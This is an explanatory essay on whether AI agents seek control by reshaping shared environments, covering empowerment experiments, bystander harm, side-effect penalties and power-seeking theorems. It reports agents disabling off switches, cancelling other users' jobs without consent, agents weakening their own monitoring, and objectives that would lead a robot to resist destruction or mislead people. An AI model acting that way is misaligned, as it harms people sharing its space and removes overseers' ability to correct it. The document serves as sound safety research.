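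People without a set goal behave in ways compatible with seeking control. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had adults and children play a modified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what the game was about. Players who unlocked more achievements also had higher empowerment, which kept rising after the variety of situations they encountered had levelled off. Part of this correlation comes from how empowerment was measured, because the researchers summed it over all the situations in which a player had tried things out, and achievements mark changes that a player can bring about. Curiosity about what each tool does could also produce the same pattern.

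No building experiment described so far included a second party in the world while an agent was changing it. In the block worlds, the other bodies existed only in the estimates. Crafter has animals and monsters but no other player, and it generates a new map for every game, so nothing an agent builds carries over to the next. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extended empowerment to several agents at once in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They studied a flock and a pair of agents joined by a tendon, and saw organisation emerge within the group.

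It is also hard to separate the effect of a changed environment from the effect of the effort spent changing it. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) does this with simulated organisms that spend energy to release a chemical into their surroundings. In a sham version, the organisms used the same energy but the chemical never appeared. Over 50,000 generations, their behaviour was equally complex in both versions and did not become more complex in either. Changing the surroundings therefore had no measurable effect on how these organisms behaved, although the experiment's fixed genetic code may have left them little room to respond. A similar control in Crafter, in which tables used up wood but did not block zombies, would help to show whether the walls were shelters.

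In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), several agents altered a shared world, but their reward was food. They learned to water a nutritious plant, spread its seeds and remove the weeds that crowded it out. This happened only when wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. In groups of more than about five, agents that ate the crop without tending it prevented farming from taking hold, unless new agents could inherit the behaviour of successful ones. Once a small group had learned to farm, it kept farming even after wild food became plentiful again. Hamon and colleagues call this lock-in, but the simulation restored the land to its initial condition every 1,024 steps, so the agents' training carried over from one episode to the next and their fields did not.

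## When one party's gain in control is another's loss

The climber and the flyer were each alone in their worlds, so what they built could not harm or help anyone else. When two parties share a place, a change made by one can reduce the other's options, leave them as they were or add to them.

### Two parties in one corridor

Suppose a robot and a person share a corridor of eight cells in a row, with crates in cells 3 and 6. The robot starts in cell 1 and the person in cell 8. They can step around each other, but neither can get past a crate. The robot also operates a hoist that can lift any crate and put it down elsewhere. If we count only the cells that each can walk to once the hoist has stopped, both start with two cells, or 1 bit of empowerment.

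| What the hoist does | Robot can reach | Person can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 cells (1 bit) | 2 cells (1 bit) |
| Moves the crate in cell 3 to a storeroom | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 2 cells (1 bit) |
| Moves both crates to a storeroom | 8 cells (3 bits) | 8 cells (3 bits) |
| Moves the crate in cell 3 to cell 7 | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 1 cell (0 bits) |

Clearing both crates gives both parties more control. Clearing only the crate in cell 3 leaves the person's options unchanged, so the two parties' control is independent in that case. Putting that crate in cell 7 traps the person, which creates a conflict.

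A robot that counted only its own options would clear both crates if it had time, and the person would benefit by luck. If it had time to move only one crate, it would be indifferent between the storeroom and cell 7, because it can reach five cells either way. If the storeroom were slightly further away, the robot would trap the person to save a few seconds. One party can therefore suffer a serious loss even when the other gains very little. Whether premise 4 holds in practice depends on how often harmful changes like this one are possible in shared places, and on how often agents choose them.

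### An assistant that serves one person

Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens when an assistant helps one person in a space that someone else also uses. Their simulations include a user, an assistant and a bystander. The assistant works to increase the user's control or to help the user reach a goal. It never seeks control for itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that do. But they show what can happen to people whose control an agent's objective leaves out, which would include the people around a robot that sought control for itself.

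Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and call the expected total J. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between two such totals:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

Both assistants work in the same world with the same user and bystander. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to the reference.

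A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which this must happen. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment but lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same situation. Let δ be the least that any such action costs the bystander. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the episode. Finally, let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The theorem states that

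if η × δ > ε, then D > 0

Closing a passage that the bystander needs is a trade-off action if it helps the user. If each such action reduces the bystander's control by at least half a bit, and the trained assistant takes four more of them, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. The bystander then ends up with less control unless other differences in the assistant's behaviour make up for that loss.

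The theorem's conclusion, that the bystander loses overall, follows almost directly from its assumption that the losses outweigh the gains. The theorem doesn't show that trade-off actions are common or that assistants will choose them, but it does show why a floor plan is not enough to predict harm, because two assistants in the same room may take such actions at very different rates.

### Results from 400 small grids

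Yang and colleagues tested assistants in a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. They generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal and received a new one after reaching it. For every layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The reference assistant acted at random. The percentages below are the shares of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

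| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Greater capability sometimes reduced harm to the bystander. When assistants that maximised the user's empowerment could move any box from anywhere, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants got in the bystander's way less often because they had more ways to help the user.

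The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in almost every layout, perhaps because a moving bystander interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so assistants using it may have had less to gain from freezing anyone. Both kinds of assistant worked in the same layouts, so the gap is hard to attribute to the layouts themselves. When assistants had to stand next to a box to move it, the two objectives did not differ significantly.

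The rates count every loss of empowerment, however small, so they don't measure how much control the bystanders lost. They are also consistent with both parties gaining control in some layouts. Even at a rate of 56%, the bystander did at least as well as with the reference assistant in 44 of the 100 layouts, although nothing in the assistant's objective protected the bystander.

### How the bystanders lost control

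Yang and colleagues also watched what the assistants did in the layouts where bystanders lost the most. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal. It could not pull them back, so it stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes took them from the sides of the grid, built a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. A third could have moved a box that trapped the bystander in a corner but left it there, since the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

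Only the assistants that pushed and pulled boxes made the grid itself worse for the bystander, and in both cases the assistant blocked the bystander partly with its own body. Freezing someone interferes with that person directly but leaves the surroundings unchanged. The results are therefore better evidence that an assistant can harm a bystander by ignoring them than that it will reshape the environment against them.

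Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the baseline. An assistant that acts at random sometimes frees the bystander by accidentally moving the box, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment by comparison, even though it changes nothing compared with having no assistant. Yang and colleagues treat the random assistant as a stand-in for no assistance, but random moves can also block someone who was free, so a bystander could be better or worse off with a random assistant than with none. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a bystander would be better off without the assistant.

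How often the bystander loses control also depends on the layouts. The program that generated them started the user in a spot with few exits and put boxes around it, which gave the assistant something to fix. It placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where a party had to collect a key before entering a goal, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Since the rate can rise from about half to 96% with a new kind of puzzle, we can infer little from it about how often bystanders would be disempowered in a hospital or an office.

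The estimate of empowerment was also very local. For each possible first move, the program simulated three steps, with everything after that move chosen at random, and then checked how much the first move had affected where the bystander ended up. This method detects a box beside the bystander but would miss the loss of a room on the far side of a larger building. The simulated bystanders did not adapt either, whereas a person could ask the robot to move or complain to its owner.

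### Agents that each seek their own control

Shah and colleagues come closer to the case in premise 4, because each of their agents maximises its own empowerment while another does the same. Everyone else's actions count as noise, so an agent can lose control even if nobody blocks its path.

In one system, a tendon joined two pendulums, so each pulled on the other as it moved. When one agent was much stronger, it came to dominate the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, they cooperated. Neither agent was instructed to compete or to help.

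Relative strength is therefore another factor in whether control-seeking agents come into conflict. This gives some reason to worry about machines much more powerful than the people around them, although two pendulums are far simpler than people and machines sharing a street, and neither pendulum could rebuild anything. Salge and colleagues also report that coordinated groups of agents raised their overall empowerment in earlier studies. There is less reason to expect such coordination from an agent that doesn't need the other party.

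### When everyone has an assistant

One possible response to Yang and colleagues' findings is to give the bystander an assistant too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested such arrangements with agents built on current language models. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several simulated users needed the same limited resource. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding fixes to a software release, patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. For each scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone.

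The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when their agents could send each other messages. With the shared computing budget, teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The gap was narrower in the software queue, with 81% for the Opus 5 teams and 92% for the coordinator. When one user in a joint order or booking made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

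Much of the loss came from inaction and poor timing, and nobody had tried to take influence over the result from the users affected. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the request was not yet in the text it was working from.

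Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without their agreement an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Agents running Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and those running Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such takeovers usually produced more total value than other episodes of the same scenario. One user can therefore lose while the group gains, and designers who measure only total value could easily overlook the behaviour. A language model judged whether the other user had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

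These experiments measure completed work and honoured requests, not empowerment, and Paliskara and colleagues deliberately made the resources scarce. Scarcity alone can't explain the teams' results, because the coordinator faced the same shortage. In several cases, a modest change eliminated the teams' disadvantage. Adding an agent to direct the others and rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, three added instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

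To improve joint orders, Paliskara and colleagues changed the shared system instead of the agents, blocking checkout until the agent placing the order had read its waiting messages. When they reran failed orders, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with the block and 46% without it. As in the corridor, everyone gains from the change, because agents are more likely to act on each other's messages. But it needed a designer who could see the whole system, and shared systems that develop without a designer may have nobody who can do this.

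### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to build caution into an agent's objective. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how much weight that change gets. With a suitable β, an agent that gets a large reward for making an omelette will still break eggs, but an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase even if knocking it over would save a few steps.

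Their measure, relative reachability, starts with R(x; y), which is 1 if the world is already in state y, lower the longer the agent would need to get there from x, and 0 if it never could. The penalty averages the losses over all states s:

d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The penalty applies only to reductions in reachability, and it grows with the size of the reduction. An agent that breaks a hundred vases receives a larger penalty than one that breaks a single vase, because it has put more states out of reach.

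The choice of baseline can create strange incentives. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and simulating what would follow from each.

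Relative reachability still measures what the agent can reach, and people may be able to do less than the agent. After the hoist puts a crate in cell 7 of the corridor, the robot can lift it out again, so no arrangement of the corridor is permanently lost. The penalty is therefore zero if delays don't matter and small if they do. But the person, who has no hoist, cannot leave cell 8 until the robot removes the crate.

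Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a broader version called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it does not pursue and checks how each action would affect its ability to pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of extra reward *i* the agent could collect by taking action *a* in state *s* and then doing as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. The extra rewards don't have to resemble anything people care about. In Turner and colleagues' small grids, five randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour, because an action that ruins one goal tends to make many others harder to achieve.

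The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Of the measures considered here, this one bears most directly on premise 1, since it discourages an agent from extending its own control. But some gains take time to appear. The version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the off switch in tests, because doing nothing at that moment left it almost as able to disable the switch a step later.

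Penalising gains would discourage a robot from building a ramp that helped it get upstairs more easily, even if the ramp helped a wheelchair user just as much. The penalty would be the same if the ramp blocked someone's door, unless the blocked door affected one of the robot's extra rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the method more flexible by allowing any scoring function in place of Q and adjusting the strength of the penalty during use, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. A scoring function could measure a bystander's options, but someone would have to know who the bystanders are and how to measure what they can do.

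Yang and colleagues add that a state can remain reachable while a person loses influence over it. If a robot decides when an office worker can ride the elevator, the worker may still visit every floor each day but have no say in when. A measure based only on which floors are accessible would not detect this loss.

### Putting other people's control in the objective

*Be Considerate* (2021) observes that an agent need not avoid side effects that everyone likes. It therefore has the agent consider how its actions affect the future welfare and agency of others, with an adjustable weight that makes it anything from self-centred to selfless. Such an agent would be able to tell a useful ramp from an obstructive one if it could estimate the effects on each person.

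Yang and colleagues tried a simple version, joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on the 110 layouts with keys. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also earned more reward, but users earned significantly less. Buyers might reasonably hesitate over an assistant that serves them less well for the sake of strangers, so competition could discourage companies from adopting joint empowerment even where it helps.

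Maximising a plain sum can also sacrifice one person to help another. Suppose a second person takes the robot's place in cell 1 of the corridor and an assistant operates the hoist. If the assistant does nothing, the two people have 2 bits in total. Moving the crate from cell 3 to cell 7 raises the total to 2.32 bits but leaves the person in cell 8 with none. An assistant that maximised the sum would prefer either storeroom option, but if the storeroom were full, it would move the crate to cell 7 and trap that person. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights have no special justification. The assistant must also know which actions every bystander could take.

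*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* deals with the problem of sacrifice by giving most weight to the people with least power. It combines each person's individual power, *I*, into a single figure:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum runs over everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1 and each cell counts as one possible goal that a person can reliably reach, P is 0 when the hoist does nothing and −0.26 when it traps the person in cell 8. P rises to 0.51 if the crate from cell 3 goes to the storeroom, and to 2 if both crates do. An assistant guided by P would therefore leave the corridor alone if the only alternative were to trap someone.

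With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can outweigh taking someone's last bit, but large enough gains to two such people can. Raising ξ to 2 extends this protection to cases where up to three such people gain. The designer's choice of ξ would matter a great deal in a city, where a change might help thousands of people a little and trap one.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The robot directly reshaped its environment in a way that benefited the person. It also moved aside, which Yang and colleagues' assistants failed to do when they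 stood in a gap or on a bystander's goal. The grid contained only one person, so the test could not show how the robot would handle a conflict between people.

The objective may also produce behaviour that people would not welcome. According to *A Fair Objective*, a robot that considers itself helpful would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make them less able to achieve their goals. The formula also leaves out the robot's own power. A robot that shared all its research could gain far more power than the people it served, without lowering P, if some of the results were useful only to machines.

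## Whether AI agents with ordinary tasks reshape their surroundings

Most of the agents in the experiments so far had objectives that included someone's control or influence, which is rare among the agents that people put to work. For agents with ordinary tasks, such as delivering parcels or fixing bugs, premise 1 depends on whether those tasks reward control. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that most goals reward it, in a limited sense and in simplified worlds.

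### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads only to room A, while the right one leads to rooms B, C and D. The robot stays forever in whichever room it enters. A reward function gives each room a number. The robot plans perfectly and maximizes only long-run reward, so it heads for the room with the highest number.

We can predict which way the robot will probably go without knowing its reward function. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms. Room A gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the robot goes left in six cases and right in eighteen.

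The proof shows that if an assignment of rewards makes left the best choice, swapping A's reward with B's makes right the best choice. Each assignment that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, so right is at least as good as left in at least half of the assignments, whatever the four numbers are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this minimum to three-quarters in a similar example, because A's reward can also be swapped with C's or D's. It also extends the result to agents that plan imperfectly, as long as changing their goal can redirect them.

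Being shut down is like entering room A, because it leaves the agent in one state for good. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, the agent does better by staying alive under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

*Optimal Policies* defines power as how well an agent could do, on average, across a range of possible goals. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 0.5 from the left corridor and 0.75 from the right, where it can pick the best of three rooms. Its empowerment, the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms it can reach, is 0 bits on the left and 1.58 on the right. Both measures are higher on the right, but only power depends on which goals we consider likely.

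The result also depends on foresight. A robot that cares only about its next step compares only the two corridors, not the rooms behind them. If the corridors' rewards come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to go either way.

### From keeping options to changing the world

The robot at the fork changes only its own position. *Optimal Policies* also considers a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Keeping options open gives this robot a reason to leave its surroundings alone. Most goals favour not breaking the vase straight away, because once the vase is broken, the robot can never again reach a state in which it is whole.

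Under the paper's definition of power, a robot that gives no weight to delay does not increase its power by putting a ramp over some steps. Anything it could reach after building the ramp was already within its reach, since it could build the ramp first. Such a robot can keep or lose power, but it cannot expect to gain any. This fits the paper's treatment of power-seeking as relative, in which one action seeks more power than another if it leaves the agent with more power.

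A robot therefore needs some further reason to build, such as repetition or urgency. If the ramp takes an hour to build and saves five minutes per delivery, it makes up the building time after twelve deliveries. A robot with a thousand parcels should therefore build it, even with no interest in control for its own sake, but a robot with only one should take the long way round. Urgency matters if someone might take the timber away tomorrow. Waiting then risks losing everything the ramp would have made possible, so the robot faces the same kind of choice as it did at the fork.

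Reshaping the surroundings can also take more time or effort than it is worth. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but becoming one would take too much time. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources on the way, because that would delay the delivery. Many tasks people give agents are errands of this kind.

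Showing that such agents would harm other people requires a further step in the argument. *Optimal Policies* conjectures that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment," but acknowledges that nobody yet formally understood when or why power-seeking disempowers others.

### Whether the theorems describe trained agents

The calculation at the fork gives every assignment of rewards the same weight, but developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show that the person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the available actions, most permutations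 of the values would produce a criminal, but the person is no more dangerous than before.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) had already partly answered this kind of objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Training rules out many goals, but it leaves all those that would have produced the same behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so their training was equally compatible with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

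Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation unlike any it met in training. If carrying on would let it reach *n* states that it could keep returning to, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals compatible with its training favour carrying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

The proof assumes that the agent picked its goal at random from those compatible with its training, which is much of what Thorstad disputes. It also assumes that the agent can never return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, whereas a coding agent that opens an unfamiliar repository still finds familiar languages and tools. Rewards must not be negative either, so the theorem does not cover an agent that is penalized for every extra step and would do best to finish early. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.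 Their result shows that training can fail to rule out unwanted goals, but not how often real agents acquire them.

Thorstad also objects that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we partition room A into ten identical cubicles and treat each as a separate end state. Left now leads to ten of the thirteen end states, so most assignments favour it. Thorstad's own version, Dreamland, is a large, closed network of harmless states in which an agent might count sheep. If agents really prefer whichever side has more states, we could keep them out of trouble by building them a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents prefer. The problem is especially serious for agents that build, because a heap of bricks can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and for most goals the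 differences between nearly all of them don't matter.

Gallow also reaches a mixed conclusion, by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so we could not predict whether it would rebuild a room or leave it alone. A tendency appears when the agent makes several choices in a row. If it is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably wait on the first day. With ten prizes and no other differences between them, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best.

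This is a bias toward having more choices later, which is not the same as a bias toward survival or resources. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, the agent is more likely to play. By the same reasoning, it might prefer a half-finished building to a finished one if the half-finished one left it more choices to make.

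Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. If one path offers everything another does and something more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and the options in many such choices cannot be ranked by power.

In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and spreads the rest evenly. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

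Most building projects involve this kind of trade-off. An agent that is easy to please might fill in a dangerous hole and leave everything else alone, while one that is hard to please might clear the whole site for the one thing it wants. We would need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which it would do. Tarsney argues that the prediction becomes much stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It is weaker in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and seeking more is risky.

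An agent that seeks power does not necessarily take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, they are at least partly competing for power.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek built at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and they could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, every hider received a reward of 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 96 of the game's 240 steps,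 the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there were no other rewards, so the agents earned nothing directly for touching a box.

In a game of hide-and-seek, the AI agents at first only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

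Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

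This is good evidence that an ordinary goal can lead agents to change their surroundings. It also shows agents using those changes to take options away from others, which the block-building agents had no opportunity to do. But the game rewarded such behaviour unusually well. One team's gain was always the other's loss, and the hiders had time to build undisturbed. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, whereas in an office someone could move the object back.

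The hiders and seekers also had identical bodies and, in the reported experiments, shared one trained policy. The shelters therefore suited the hiders' task rather than abilities that only the hiders had. For premise 4, this means that agents can come into conflict over a shared space even when their bodies are the same. The result does not support premise 2, because either team could have used the walls in the same way if their roles had been swapped.

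The behaviour was also hard to learn. When Baker and colleagues varied how much experience went into each training update, agents trained with the smaller amounts never reached the stage at which hiders locked the ramps. Agents also went through fewer stages when the layout varied less from game to game.

### Coding agents and the code they leave behind

Coding agents are a more current test because they work in an environment made of text, which they can edit freely. In March 2026, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* described one such agent, Claude Code, as a niche constructor.

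According to the paper, Claude Code made an average of 21.2 tool calls per task without human intervention, and the 99.9th percentile of its working time per turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures measure how much the agent did unaided, not what the code was like afterwards or whether it had become easier for the agent to work with.

Another of the paper's examples is closer to a measured change. In nanochat, programmer Andrej Karpathy's project for training small language models, AI agents made 110 improvements to the code in 12 hours without human help. Because the code trains models, the paper describes the agents as modifying the infrastructure that will produce their successors. The agents were clearly changing an environment, but improving that code was their task, and faster training code is also useful to humans who train models.

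People use coding agents to change code, so the interesting part of the niche-construction claim is that the changes suit the agent. A version of Salge and Polani's replacement test could check this. The agent would maintain one copy of a repository for six months while human programmers added the same features to another. A fresh copy of the agent and programmers who had seen neither version would then attempt the same new tasks in both. If the agent did better in the agent-maintained version and the programmers did worse, that would support premises 2 and 4 together. If both did better there, the agent would just have made the code easier to work with in general. *Punctuated Equilibria* reports no such comparison, so its claim remains a plausible analogy.

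Coding agents may not rebuild code on purpose for their own later benefit. If training rewards each task separately, an agent gains nothing by making the next task easier, just as the robot with one parcel gains nothing from a ramp. It might still leave behind code that suits it, perhaps because it repeats habits that it finds easy to follow, but the fit would be a by-product. This could change if developers rewarded agents for their performance over months of work on the same project, because making later tasks easier could then increase an agent's reward.

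Direct reshaping and accommodation mix easily in software. Many developers, for example, add an instruction file to their repository that tells coding agents how to build and test the project. This is accommodation when a developer writes the file, but direct reshaping when an agent writes notes there for its own later sessions, even if the text is identical. Such a file suits an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last, but it also helps a new human colleague. It would make things worse for people only if it replaced documentation written for them, or if the code came to depend on conventions they found hard to follow.

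### A tendency or a way of finishing the task

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Monitoring is part of an agent's surroundings, and weakening it matters more than leaving a repository untidy because people rely on it to influence what the agent does next. Individual incidents show that agents can do this, but to know whether they tend to, we would need to know how many times agents had the same opportunity and left the monitoring alone.

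The theorems suggest a way to distinguish a general interest in control from the pursuit of a particular task. An agent that removes an obstacle only when it blocks the current task is probably just trying to finish. If the agent also removes obstacles that are not in its way, and does so more often when it expects to keep working in the same place, keeping options open becomes a better explanation. A researcher could independently vary the obstacle's position and the expected length of the work. The comparison should include agents explicitly told not to touch the obstacle, because some agents may make changes after misreading what they were allowed to do.

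Thorstad would expect well-trained agents to show restraint, because an agent can have several goals at once. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and cites its refusal as evidence that language models show similar restraint. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act in the middle of a long task, particularly when the harm is much less obvious than giving people cancer.

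However, Premise 1 does not require agents to have a general interest in control. As far as anyone can tell, the hiders had no such interest, yet they rearranged almost everything they could move. If many ordinary tasks include an obstacle that an agent can remove, agents could change a great deal just by doing their jobs. The changes would then depend on the tasks people assign, and two agents with the same abilities but different jobs might change the same environment in opposite ways.

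## Niche construction in evolutionary biology

The idea of a coding agent as a niche constructor comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists agree that organisms alter the selection pressures on themselves and others, but disagree about how much this adds to the theory of evolution. They have also studied when building benefits the organism that does it, which is a puzzle because building takes effort and neighbours can often use the result without helping.

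### From earthworms to equations

Charles Darwin's last book, published in 1881, was about earthworms. As Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996) explain in *Niche Construction*, worms burrow, drag organic material into the soil, mix it with minerals and leave casts that support microbes. Over many generations this changes the soil's structure and chemistry, so worms today live in conditions their ancestors helped create.

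Evolutionary theory has usually concentrated on how environments shape organisms, rather than how organisms shape environments. Levins and Lewontin (1985), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, compared the usual view to cutting a key for an existing lock, and objected that organisms partly determine the environment they adapt to. Thrushes break snail shells on stones, so the stones at the foot of a tree are part of a thrush's environment, but not of a woodpecker's, which uses the bark. This is close to Gibson's idea of an affordance and involves no change to the stones. Levins and Lewontin also described organisms physically changing their environments. For example, photosynthesis added large amounts of oxygen to the air, and today's land species have evolved to live in an atmosphere very different from the one the earliest cells faced.

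In a 1983 essay, Lewontin expressed the contrast in equations. O is the state of the organisms, E is the state of their environment, and d/dt means the rate of change over time. The usual view is

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

How the organisms change depends on both their own state and the environment's. The environment may change too, for instance as the climate cools, but the organisms have no effect on it. Lewontin's alternative gives them one:

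dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

In the coupled model, the environment changes in response to the organisms adapting to it, whereas a fixed-environment model sets dE/dt, the environment's rate of change, to zero.

A simple model shows how much niche construction can matter. Suppose O describes the organisms and E describes their environment on the same scale, and the organisms are well adapted when the two are equal. O starts at 0, E starts at 10, and natural selection closes the gap at the rate dO/dt = E − O. In a fixed environment, the organisms end up at 10. If they also change the environment to suit themselves at the same rate (dE/dt = O − E), both end up at 5. If they change the environment nine times as fast as they evolve, both end up at 1, and the environment accounts for 90% of the change. The fit is perfect in all three cases, so a good fit alone doesn't show how much of it came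 from niche construction.

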